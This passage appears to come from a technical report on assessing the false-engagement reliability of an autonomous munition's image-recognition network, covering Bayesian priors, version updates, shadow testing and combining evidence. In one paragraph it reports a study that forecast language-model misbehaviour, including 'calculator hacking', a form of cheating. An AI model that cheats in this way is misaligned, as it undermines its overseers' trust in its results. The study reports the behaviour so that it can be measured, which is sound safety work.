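Rushby explains that this rule ensures thorough testing and also forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because engineers must derive the tests from them. Code that none of these tests reaches may do something the requirements don't call for. The rule is almost no use for a neural network, because the program that runs the network repeats the same few operations on every image. A handful of photographs could exercise every line and branch, but the network's decisions about tractors depend on its weights, which code coverage doesn't measure.

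Most importantly, following the process is no longer linked to removing faults when the component is a neural network. When a reviewer finds a mistake in the guard, an engineer can correct it and show that the rest of the program is unchanged. Retraining the network does not guarantee either result. Developers normally stop training when the error rate on test images is low enough, so they can follow the process exactly and still deliver a network they know makes mistakes.

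Strigini and Povyakalo's argument depends on a process that can plausibly end with no faults, so it can't support a probability of perfection for the network. The model of products could still describe how the pfd varies between networks. But learning that variation would require a good estimate of each earlier network's pfd, which means repeating the long test campaign for each one.

Careful development still makes the test results more credible, although it does not add a prior of its own. Version records show which network the engineers tested, and checks on the data can reveal photographs that appear in both the training and test sets.

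### Standards for machine learning

Standards bodies have recognised that the older documents do not fit machine learning. SAE International's *SAE AIR6988* reviews whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with it and outlines what a new standard would need. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing that standard together, as ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still in development in October 2025, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

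ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance for AI that assists people (its Level 1) or works alongside them (Level 2). A munition that attacks without human confirmation would belong in Level 3, which that guidance does not cover.

Defence guidance more directly covers the kind of software the munition uses. UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* gives object detection and recognition software for surveillance as one example of what it covers. Jin (2025) proposes that the US Department of Defense assess AI through explicit claims, each with its own evidence. This would at least show the assessor which premises the developer relies on.

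The Military Aviation Authority finds significant differences between AI and ordinary software in the detailed requirements and how engineers verify them, and says the resulting risks may be hard to quantify. It cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", that is, designing the system to depend less on the AI. For early applications it recommends neural networks that stay fixed after training, a defined range of operating conditions, and conventional safety monitors that limit what the whole system can do. Its notice concerns flight and aircraft safety systems, but the munition's guard is the same kind of safety monitor.

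The authority also wants developers to set performance targets for AI components and show, with confidence that matches the risk, that the components meet them. Following a process therefore does not excuse the munition's developer from showing how often the network fails. The authority adds that testing every foreseeable condition is infeasible and that testing cannot replace careful development, so a developer needs both.

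No published study appears to link compliance with any of these documents to a measured failure rate. Even for conventional software, this link is poorly understood. An FAA report describes how NASA researchers had to write out the safety argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. Shaw told a software engineering conference in July 2026 that the field still has no systematic understanding of the relative merits of its assurance methods (*Correctness, confidence, and context*).

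Collecting such evidence for weapons would require extensive testing. Suppose an assessor wanted 95% confidence that at least 90% of networks built to a certain standard have a pfd of at most 1 in 10,000. As with the verified guards, the assessor would need 29 networks, all of which met the limit. Testing each one on 30,000 representative demands would take 870,000 demands, even if the assessor treated every pass as proof that the network met the limit.

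## Earlier model versions and predecessor systems

A weapons developer may have too few past products to prove much about its process, but it often has one close relative of the new munition to point to, which is the version before it. Suppose the army has fielded a first version of the munition, and the developer has since retrained the network with 5,000 extra pictures of vehicles in snow. The developer's argument for a prior is short:

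1. The old version has a low probability of failure on demand (pfd).
2. The new version is no worse than the old one.
3. The new version therefore has a low pfd, even before anyone tests it.

Regulators use similar ideas. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) cite the American procedure for medical devices, which simplifies approval for a device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law, which requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before. In both cases the developer must show that the new system is no worse than the old one, whereas the argument for a prior takes this as a premise. The assessor therefore needs grounds for it before the new version's tests begin.

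### How much of the old version's credit carries over

Littlewood and colleagues call the second premise "not worse than the existing system", or NWTES, and give it a probability:

P(pfd of new version ≤ pfd of old version) = c

They then look for the worst-case mean pfd of the new version, the highest probability of failure on the next demand that the assessor's beliefs allow. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the old pfd is at most 0.001 and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The new pfd is sure to be within 0.001 only if both beliefs are true. In the worst case the 1% doubt and the 10% doubt never coincide, so both beliefs are true with a probability of only 89%. The worst prior puts that 89% at a pfd of exactly 0.001 and the other 11% at a pfd of 1:

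0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.11

| Confidence that the new version is no worse (c) | Worst-case mean pfd before testing | After 10 clean tests | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten tests. After that the bound settles at 0.001, and further failure-free tests can't lower it, because "at most 0.001" allows the old version to be exactly that bad and "no worse" allows the new version to be equally bad.

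The old version therefore provides a confidence bound for the new one, like those discussed earlier, but with the doubt about the comparison subtracted from the confidence level. The next table applies this to the munition, with the assessor 90% confident that the old pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. The last two columns give the worst-case chance that a fleet with the new network completes 10,000 demands without a false engagement.

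| c | Confidence that the new pfd is at most 1 in 100,000 | After 1,000 clean tests of the new version | After 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| 90% | 80% | 77% | 88% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 81% |

The value of c matters most when the developer has done little new testing, which is when the developer most wants to use this argument. The table also assumes that the 90% confidence in the old version is justified. Justifying it by the classical method, as noted earlier, takes about 230,000 demands without a failure, far more than one fleet ever faces.

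Frequent updates quickly reduce the confidence carried over from earlier versions, because each comparison adds more doubt. If the assessor starts 99% confident in the first version's limit and is 95% confident that each later version is no worse than the one before, six months of monthly updates reduce the guaranteed confidence to 69%, and twenty months reduce it to zero. Testing each version without failures can restore some of that confidence. Littlewood and colleagues prove that, under their worst-case priors, such tests never lower the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse.

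### Why the floor remains for a learned predecessor

The bound can fall below 0.001 if the old system may be perfect. Suppose the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of a pfd of exactly zero. If the old system is perfect, a new one that is no worse must be perfect too. With c at 90%, the probability that both systems are perfect is at least 50% + 90% − 100% = 40%. Each clean test then makes perfection more probable. The worst-case mean falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 tests and 0.000037 after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

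The overlap is essential. If the assessor gave the old system only a 10% chance of perfection, then under the worst prior all of that 10% would fall in cases where the new system is worse, and the floor would apply again. Belief in the old system's perfection helps only to the extent that it exceeds the assessor's doubt that the new system is at least as good.

The munition's assessor cannot justify a nonzero probability that the old network was perfect at telling tractors from tanks, so the overlap is zero and the floor stays at whatever limit the old version's evidence supports. For the guard, suppose the old version had a 90% probability of perfection and an engineer changes one line. The assessor may be 95% confident that the change did no harm, in which case the probability that both versions are perfect is at least 85%.

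Littlewood and colleagues find one other way to remove the floor. If the assessor can defend a complete probability distribution for the old pfd and is certain that the new system is no worse, clean tests can push the bound arbitrarily low, even if the assessor gives no probability to the system being perfect. Any doubt about the comparison brings a floor back. In one of their examples, the old pfd follows a Beta(1, 1000) distribution, with a mean of about 0.001. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the floor is 0.000105, and at 99% confidence it is 0.00001. The old system has a 10% chance of being better than the first figure and a 1% chance of being better than the second, which equals the assessor's doubt at each confidence level. All of that doubt could apply to the cases where the old system is that good, leaving no belief that the new system is equally good.

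### Why the old distribution is not a cautious prior

Littlewood and colleagues show that reusing the old version's distribution as the new version's prior gives results that are too optimistic once testing starts, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. Reuse can look cautious in that case because the new version may well be better.

In their example the old system's pfd follows a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, again with a mean of about 0.001, and the new system passes 100,000 tests. Each clean test adds one to the second number of a Beta distribution, and the mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Reusing the old distribution therefore gives a mean pfd of

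0.9 / (0.9 + 900 + 100,000) = 0.0000089

The worst case consistent with "no worse" is 0.0000263 false engagements per demand, about three times as high. Over the fleet's 10,000 demands, this raises the expected number of false engagements from 0.09 to 0.26.

The worst prior leaves belief in pfds below 0.0000363 unchanged and moves all belief in higher pfds down to that value. This is consistent with the premise because it only shifts belief towards the new system being better than the old one. But a system with a pfd of 0.001 would almost certainly fail at least once in 100,000 tests, while one with a pfd of 0.0000363 has nearly a 3% chance of passing them all.

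| | Reused distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing 100,000 tests | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Probability, after passing, that the pfd is at least 0.0000363 | 2% | 64% |
| Mean pfd after passing | 0.0000089 | 0.0000263 |

The uniform prior discussed earlier misled for the same reason.

Reusing the old distribution is even less cautious when the assessor doubts the comparison, because that distribution does not reflect those doubts. With c at 90%, the same 100,000 tests give a worst-case mean of 0.000114, thirteen times the figure from reuse. Littlewood and colleagues note that the classical method, without evidence from a predecessor, needs only about 40,000 failure-free tests to support that figure with 99% confidence. A mean and a confidence bound are different quantities, but the results suggest that a poorly supported claim of "no worse" may add very little to the test evidence.

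### What changes between two versions

Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has assigned c a value, and they call the values in their own examples arbitrary. They suggest that c should be above 50% when a programmer has repaired a fault, because the programmer intends to improve the program and usually succeeds. An assessor could cautiously use exactly 50%. The value could be higher if engineers add safety checks to an otherwise unchanged system, or if they analyse both programs and find that the new one is better.

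Even with conventional software, a weapon's next version can be worse. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found that software changes for the F-35 fighter "often introduced stability problems and/or adversely affected other functionality". In a separate assessment, DOT&E reported that version 30R08 had new deficiencies in capabilities that earlier versions had delivered. A later upgrade was "predominately unusable" for most of 2025, according to DOT&E's annual report as quoted in Bloomberg's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026). These failings show that "no worse" can't be taken for granted, but they are not a sample from which to calculate c.

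The argument from repair is even weaker for a network, because retraining does not leave everything else unchanged. The new network may not even start from the old one's weights. *AWML* (2025) describes a driving-perception project whose developers make each new product model by further training a shared base model, rather than the previous product model. Successive versions still share most of their data.

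A more accurate network can also make the whole weapon worse. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies self-driving systems in which one network interprets the scene and a second determines how the car drives. If developers update the first network and leave the second unchanged, the driving can get worse, because the second was trained on the old network's internal signals. Adding a small conversion layer between the two preserved over 91% of the original driving score in the hardest test, but this does not establish that the updated system is no worse than the original.

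The munition's fixed attack threshold creates a similar dependence. Suppose the new network ranks vehicles more accurately but gives them all slightly higher scores. A tractor that scored 0.93 on the old network now scores 0.96, and the munition attacks it because the threshold is still 0.95.

### Images that the old network got right

A "negative flip" is an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured these flips on a standard collection of photographs. They replaced a network trained on 500 categories with a larger one trained on 1,000. On test images from the original 500, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. Yet 6.14% of those images went from right to wrong, which means that about 9.4% went from wrong to right. The best training method they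 compared cut the flips to 3.49%.

This update passes the "no worse" test because c concerns the average failure rate, which improved. When Ricci and colleagues kept the smaller network and only added the new categories, the error rate on the old ones rose to 28.40%. Doubling the number of categories is a much bigger change than adding pictures of snow, so the munition's flips should be rarer. But the experiment shows that a developer cannot assume an update only removes errors.

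Flips also make c depend on the operational profile. Suppose the retrained munition no longer attacks snow-covered tractors but has begun to attack some tractors with a front loader. It may be better than the old version in January but worse in June. An assessor who compared the versions on winter data would have good grounds for c only in winter.

### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

If a developer shows that the new version scores at least as well as the old one on the same test images, that is good evidence about how the new version performs on those images, but much weaker evidence about how it performs on different ones.

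In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) retrained a speech recogniser six times with the same starting weights and data, changing only the random seed, which mainly affects the order of the training examples. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that scored best on the familiar recordings scored worst. More varied training data reduced the differences but did not remove them.

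Image networks, which are closer to target recognition than speech networks are, show similar effects. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports results for object detectors trained with three different seeds. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 28% of their mean, and it was at least 37% for the flir-camera-objects set. The detectors had few training examples, which probably makes the spread unusually large.

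Robustness proofs transfer especially poorly from one model version to the next. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness differed by 83 percentage points between the best and worst of ten seeds. In an earlier study that it cites, the ordinary accuracy of a standard image network varied by only half a point over 50 seeds. A verifier's results for the old munition are therefore almost no evidence about the new one, even if both networks are equally accurate, so the developer has to run the verifier again.

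Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how variation in scores between seeds affects claims that one medical-imaging model is better than another. If the standard deviation between seeds is one percentage point, the observed gap has to exceed about three points before such a claim is safe. Gaps of about one point are unreliable however large the test set is.

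This result applies fully to comparisons of training methods. The army, however, will field one particular network with fixed weights, and a large enough representative test measures that network's error rate directly, whatever another seed would have produced. Seed variation matters more narrowly for the munition. It shows that "we trained it the same way" is poor evidence, and that equal scores in one set of conditions do not imply equal scores in another.

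### A clean record makes the new version harder to trust

If two versions differ only by chance, each is equally likely to be the better one before either has a record, so c is 50%. But the army kept the old version because it did well, which is evidence that it is one of the better networks its training process could have produced. The new version has not yet passed any such selection, so c should be below 50%.

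Suppose the pfds of networks from this process follow the Beta(1, 1000) distribution, and that each retraining is an independent draw from it. After 10,000 clean demands, the old version's pfd follows a Beta(1, 11000) distribution. The chance that a fresh network is no worse is then

1,000 / (1,000 + 11,000) = 8%

The first two premises of the developer's argument therefore work against each other, because the better the old record, the less likely an unrelated new network is to match it. Real versions share data and often weights, so they are not independent draws, and any confidence above this low probability has to come from what they share. The assessor also has to choose c after seeing the old version's record, because a c chosen beforehand would be too high.

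### The case for "no worse"

If the new training set contains everything in the old one, plus the pictures on which the old version failed, the two networks should make many of the same mistakes. Ricci and colleagues' results fit this. In their test, 6.14% of the images went from right to wrong, compared with about 16.6% if the two networks' errors had been unrelated. The developer can strengthen the connection between the networks by training the new one to copy the old one's correct answers, which is part of how Ricci and colleagues reduced right-to-wrong flips.

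The developer can also keep a regression suite, a fixed set of test images that every new version has to pass. It should compare the versions image by image, because overall accuracy can stay almost the same when results on individual images change. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a video-model project in which correcting a fault moved overall accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, so a check on accuracy would have accepted both the faulty and the corrected version.

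Choosing only difficult images for the suite would be a mistake. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined six updates of open language models and found that the negative flips were not simply the questions on which the old model was least sure. The suite also loses value with use. If the developer retrains ten times and keeps the network that passes, the suite has become part of training, and the assessor can no longer count it as an independent test.

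The third kind of evidence is silent parallel running, a form of the shadow mode described earlier. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes an upgrade procedure for robots in which the old version keeps control while the new one runs silently. In the munition, the old network would decide what to attack, and the new network would only record what it would have done.

This suits false engagements well. Whenever both networks would attack an object, or both would leave it alone, they succeed or fail together, so those demands cannot make one version worse than the other. Only disagreements matter:

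new rate = old rate + rate of wrong attacks by the new version alone − rate of wrong attacks by the old version alone

Investigators can ignore most demands. They can also still inspect the objects that only the new network would have attacked, because the old network did not fire on them.

Silent running greatly reduces the investigation needed but not the number of demands, because the classical test lengths still apply. Those tests now limit only what the new network adds to the old rate, not the new network's whole pfd. Limiting the addition to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 demands without a wrong attack by the new network alone, roughly the number that 30 such fleets would meet in their complete service lives.

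Proving a small improvement is harder still. Suppose the old network makes ten false engagements in a million demands, and the new one avoids five of them but adds three of its own. The new version is better, but testers would need more than five million demands for an even chance of showing this at the usual 95% confidence level.

### How well silent running predicts service

OpenAI has published a large test of a similar method for its language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted various kinds of misbehaviour to forecast their rates after release. They then compared the forecasts with the new model's behaviour in use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. When a rate changed by at least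 half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

The simplest forecast for GPT-5.4 was that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. On average over all 20 kinds, the simulation did no better than this forecast, which gives some support to the idea that a predecessor's failure rates are informative. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so the forecast was often wrong for a particular kind of failure.

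The largest error was in forecasting calculator hacking, the company's name for a form of cheating. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. The munition's required pfd is 1 in 100,000, so an underestimate of that size at that level would mean that a weapon judged acceptable was in fact unacceptable. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

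Running the new network silently in flight, while the old one controls the munition, would avoid that problem because the inputs are real. But each flight ends when the old network attacks, so there is no record of which objects the new network would have encountered if the flight had continued. The munition also has to transmit the new network's decisions before impact, and an enemy who jams the radio will block some of the most relevant records.

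### What agreement between versions can show

A long silent run in which the versions never disagree is little evidence, on its own, that both are right, because they may share errors, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows. If one model errs on 10% of inputs and another on 5%, they err together on 0.5% if their errors are independent, but on as many as 5% if the better model's errors are all shared. Disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors in the first case and none in the second.

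Two versions of one network are likely to be closer to the second case, so a decoy that fools the old munition will probably fool the new one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models were more accurate or shared characteristics.

Shared errors support a higher c, because a new version that makes the old one's mistakes and no others is exactly as good as the old one. They also make it harder to learn how good the two versions are. Agreement between the versions can therefore support the second premise of the developer's argument but not the first.

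Disagreement between the old and new models is a more useful warning, but not a dependable one. Sheng and Lu tested whether the size of the difference between the two models' outputs predicts which previously correct answers the update made wrong. This measure helped on harder mathematics and programming, but the new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions. No measure worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. They also tried sending the riskiest questions back to the old model.

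If the munition's onboard computer can run both the old and new networks, a simpler way to use the old one is to have the munition attack only when both would attack. The old network would also have made every false engagement that the pair makes, so on the same demands the pair cannot have a higher false engagement rate than the old version. The assessor no longer has to estimate how retraining changed the weights. Some doubts remain, such as whether the second network slows the first, but a c of 99% might be defensible.

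This arrangement would lead to more missed engagements, because the pair misses every tank that either network misses. If the update was meant to recognise a new type of tank, the old network would block attacks on it and the update would achieve nothing. Even where the arrangement works, the prior can be no stronger than the evidence for the old version. If that evidence supports a pfd of at most 1 in 3,300, which is the best a single fleet's clean record can support, the new version also starts from 1 in 3,300.

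## Combining several sources into one defensible prior

The munition's assessor now has several kinds of evidence, including a clean but short record for the old network, a proof about the guard, and documents showing how the engineers worked. The last step is to turn this evidence into the one or two numbers that conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs as a prior.

### What makes a stated prior defensible

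The assessor should first name the evidence behind each number. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, expect an assessor to examine everything that bears on a system's readiness before testing starts, such as code analyses and the records of similar systems. Naming the evidence also lets others ask how much it is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend comparing how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false. One measure they describe is

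[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

In the earlier example of a good and a bad munition, 3,000 clean tests had a 74% chance of occurring with the good munition and a 5% chance with the bad one, so they score 0.87. If 95% of good networks and 90% of bad ones come with complete development records, those records score only 0.03, regardless of their length.

Next, the assessor has to account for the doubt in every assumption. In Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety arguments, engineers search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. They must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining doubt, and each remaining doubt should reduce the stated confidence.

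The prior probability of perfection also has to be fixed before the tests begin, because otherwise the results can influence it and be counted twice. After 30,000 clean tests, an assessor who started with a 10% probability of perfection can claim a worst-case chance of 73% that the fleet completes its 10,000 demands without a false engagement. If the clean tests lead the assessor to misremember the starting probability as 50%, the figure rises to 92%.

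Finally, someone with no stake in the result has to accept the number. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend outside challengers whose job is to find flaws in a developer's reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could build a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe, which needs only one strong objection to succeed.

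### Why experts' numbers for rare failures are suspect

Specialists in critical software, unlike weather forecasters, seldom learn whether their judgements were right. Checking a claim that a weapon's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 230,000 demands without a failure. Testing whether a specialist who is 90% confident is right nine times in ten would require checking such claims for dozens of weapons.

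The feedback that specialists do get is misleading. A munition with a pfd of 1 in 20,000 is five times worse than the specialist claimed, but its fleet still has a 61% chance of completing 10,000 demands without a false engagement. If that happens, the specialist would count a wrong judgement as a success.

Panels of experts often use the Delphi method, in which members give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. Barrett and colleagues tried it with language models instead of experts, because other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. This makes an estimate easier to audit but does not show that it is right, and models that share errors may produce the same wrong figure.

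Avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently. But the paper also cites the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on precise risk figures while engineers had serious doubts about the O-ring seals in cold weather.

Bishop and colleagues consider expert judgement unavoidable, since nobody can be certain of a safety claim. The assessor can at least ask experts easier questions. It is hard to judge whether a one-page specification has a 5% or a 20% chance of being wrong, but reviewers have seen many specifications fail. Nobody has comparable experience to help them distinguish a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million.

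### Adding doubts and multiplying them

When an argument needs all its premises, the assessor can always add up the doubts about them, as in the case for the guard. Long arguments therefore need very strong premises. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component.

For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts as a general method. In one of their examples, a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week only if staff detect an attack (48% confidence), revise the safety case (81%) and remove the system (56%), each on time. The doubts add up to more than 100%, which leaves no confidence, while multiplying the confidences gives 22%. The product is exact here because each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

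Multiplying doubts suits a different kind of argument, in which each of two lines of evidence would support the claim by itself. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both methods missed a problem is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

An assessor also needs evidence that the sources are independent. Two arguments, each with 49% confidence, give 74% together if their doubts are independent, but Bloomfield and Rushby show that the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. In their example about unreachable code, they are only 90% confident that the two methods, testing and analysis, are diverse enough, and they multiply the combined confidence by that figure, which reduces it to 89.5%. This looks too low, because testing alone gave 95%, and by their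 own lower limit, even two completely overlapping arguments give as much confidence as the stronger one. An assessor who cannot defend independence should therefore claim 95% and treat the analysis as extra support that does not raise the figure.

Even that limit requires the assessor to state both confidences after seeing all the evidence, because evidence for one argument can change how much the assessor trusts the other.

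### What a second argument adds

British Defence Standard 00-55 suggested supporting claims about software with two arguments, called legs, one based on proof and the other on statistical testing. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models this arrangement mathematically. In the model, the claim is that the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000. The system has passed 4,602 tests, and engineers have verified it against its specification.

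Verification is weak evidence if the specification is wrong, and so is testing if the oracle, the means of judging each test result, is wrong. The two legs can fail together, because people who misunderstood the requirement when writing the specification may repeat the mistake in the oracle.

In Littlewood and Wright's most favourable example, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, but multiplying the two doubts would give about 1.5%. The example also assumes a 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, whereas independent mistakes would give 17.5%. The mistakes are therefore negatively associated in the example, although Littlewood and Wright describe the association as positive. If the chance that both are wrong rises to 25% while each keeps its own probability of being wrong, their formula gives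 a combined doubt of 9%.

Another of their examples isolates the effect. The specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the verification is infallible when the specification is right. The final doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if it is always wrong then. The result therefore changes about 450-fold depending on the assessor's opinion of how often the specification and the oracle are wrong together.

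Tests without failures can even reduce confidence in a reliability claim. Under one set of prior beliefs, 17,921 failure-free tests lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. So long a run without failures is easier to explain if the test oracle misses them, so the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. Because a bad oracle suggests a bad specification, trust in the system also falls.

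Adding a second leg of favourable evidence can also lower confidence. In another example, confidence starts at 80%. Verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone raise it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. The model assumes that a system always passes verification when the specification is wrong, so a pass makes a wrong specification somewhat more probable. Littlewood and Wright searched for such cases by computer and take no position on whether real experts would hold these beliefs, but the examples show that more favourable evidence does not always increase confidence.

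For the munition, the same people might label both the training images and the trial images. If they all mistake a certain type of tractor for an armoured vehicle, the network learns the mistake and the trial counts it as a success. Having a separate team label the trial images by inspecting the actual vehicles would remove this shared source of error.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A developer can use the same set of images three times in an assessment, first to choose among networks, then to justify the prior, and finally as the trial.

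Choosing which network to submit after seeing the test results can by itself make the evidence badly misleading. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks, each with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and tests them on 3,000 images. Each network has a 5% chance of making no errors. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 makes none. The developer can then submit that network, and its test results will appear to show with 95% confidence that its pfd is below 1 in 1,000. Networks trained on the same data share errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but nobody could say by how much.

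Using the trial to support the prior is the same mistake, because it counts the trial's results twice. In the example with a good and a bad munition, 3,000 clean tests raised the probability of the good value from 50% to 94%. An assessor who enters those tests again gets 99.6%, so the doubt falls from 6% to 0.4% with no new testing.

Double counting is harder to notice when several documents rest on the same data. A process audit, a report that the new version is no worse than the old one, and a summary of service history may all cite the same 5,000 range trials. The assessor can guard against this by listing each data set once, next to the one premise it supports, and by withholding the final trial images from the developer until the network's weights and threshold are fixed.

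### Tests that may not be independent

Assuming independence is reasonable when demands are rare and the system resets between them, as Salako and Zhao note. The munition resets between flights, but not between objects seen in the same flight. Their model has a second parameter besides the pfd, the chance that a failure follows a failure. When this chance is 100%, every test has the same outcome, so a system with a pfd of b passes any number of tests with probability 1 − b.

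Suppose the assessor gives probability θ to a pfd of at most ε, wants to claim a looser limit b and gives probability φ to positively dependent outcomes. Ignoring negative dependence, which hardly matters here, the worst-case confidence in b after n clean tests is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + φ(1 − b) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

As n grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks, but the term for dependent tests stays the same. The table applies the formula to the munition, with θ = 75% and b = 1 in 10,000. The middle columns use ε = 1 in 100,000, and the last column uses ε = 0.

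| Clean tests | No doubt about independence | 5% doubt | 5% doubt, with perfection possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |

In the third column, testing beyond about 40,000 demands lowers the confidence the assessor can justify, because easy tests become the better explanation for such a long run.

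Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a reliability claim. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support a pfd limit of about 1 in 21,000 with 99% confidence if the assessor is certain of independence. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt, the same tests support a limit of only about 1 in 10. A few failures can help, because they show that the tests can expose errors and that the outcomes are not completely dependent on one another. But if the assessor's prior belief in dependence is too strong compared with θ, isolated failures leave no confidence in the claim.

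The assessor need not assume these worst cases if there is evidence that the tests were hard enough. For example, the developer could run a deliberately weakened network through the same trial. If the network's errors appear at about the expected rate, it is much less plausible that every demand was easy.

### The dispute over using priors

People who use CBI accept a prior as long as it contains only what the evidence supports. Their best argument is that every assessment involves judgement anyway, and stating it as a number lets others challenge it. But θ is still one person's judgement, and if they wrongly set it at 90%, the answer will be wrong even when the rest of the calculation is as cautious as possible.

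A stricter view accepts only statistics from representative use. Anyone can check a count of failures, and Daniels and Tudor report that the electronics standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top integrity level. But such evidence supports only modest claims. *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) cites a result from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini) that a system has only an even chance of surviving as long again as it has already run without failure in testing. A uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) after n failure-free tests, which approaches one half as n grows, so the result is less free of priors than it may seem. It also depends on a judgement that the tests resemble real use.

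In Littlewood and Wright's model, excellent records from earlier products only modestly improved confidence in a new one. They said they would be suspicious if changing the assumptions produced a much larger improvement.

Others refuse to give software a failure probability, or at least to treat one as decisive. The aviation standard DO-178C, as Daniels and Tudor quote it, sets aside methods that predict reliability from development data because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument and showed that each could produce implausible results.

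Structured argument offers several substitutes for a probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that records how many defeaters engineers have resolved, such as five out of seven. The score does not show whether the remaining two are trivial or fatal. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, the counts alone give an uncertainty of only 0.08%. Herd and Heinemann add more by hand to allow for doubts about the data, which is a judgement much like a prior.

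Assurance 2.0 is closer to CBI than this dispute suggests. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats the Assurance 2.0 principle that no single measurement can capture confidence. Engineers using Assurance 2.0 must first show that the argument is logically sound. Bloomfield and Rushby then allow them to assign a probability, and suggest using confidence that a system has no faults as the prior for CBI.

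The refusal to give a number is most convincing when the number would replace an argument. It is less convincing when the army has to decide whether 500 munitions are too many, because the army cannot estimate how many false engagements to expect from a list of answered objections. The assessor needs the argument to identify the premises and the numbers to work out their combined effect.

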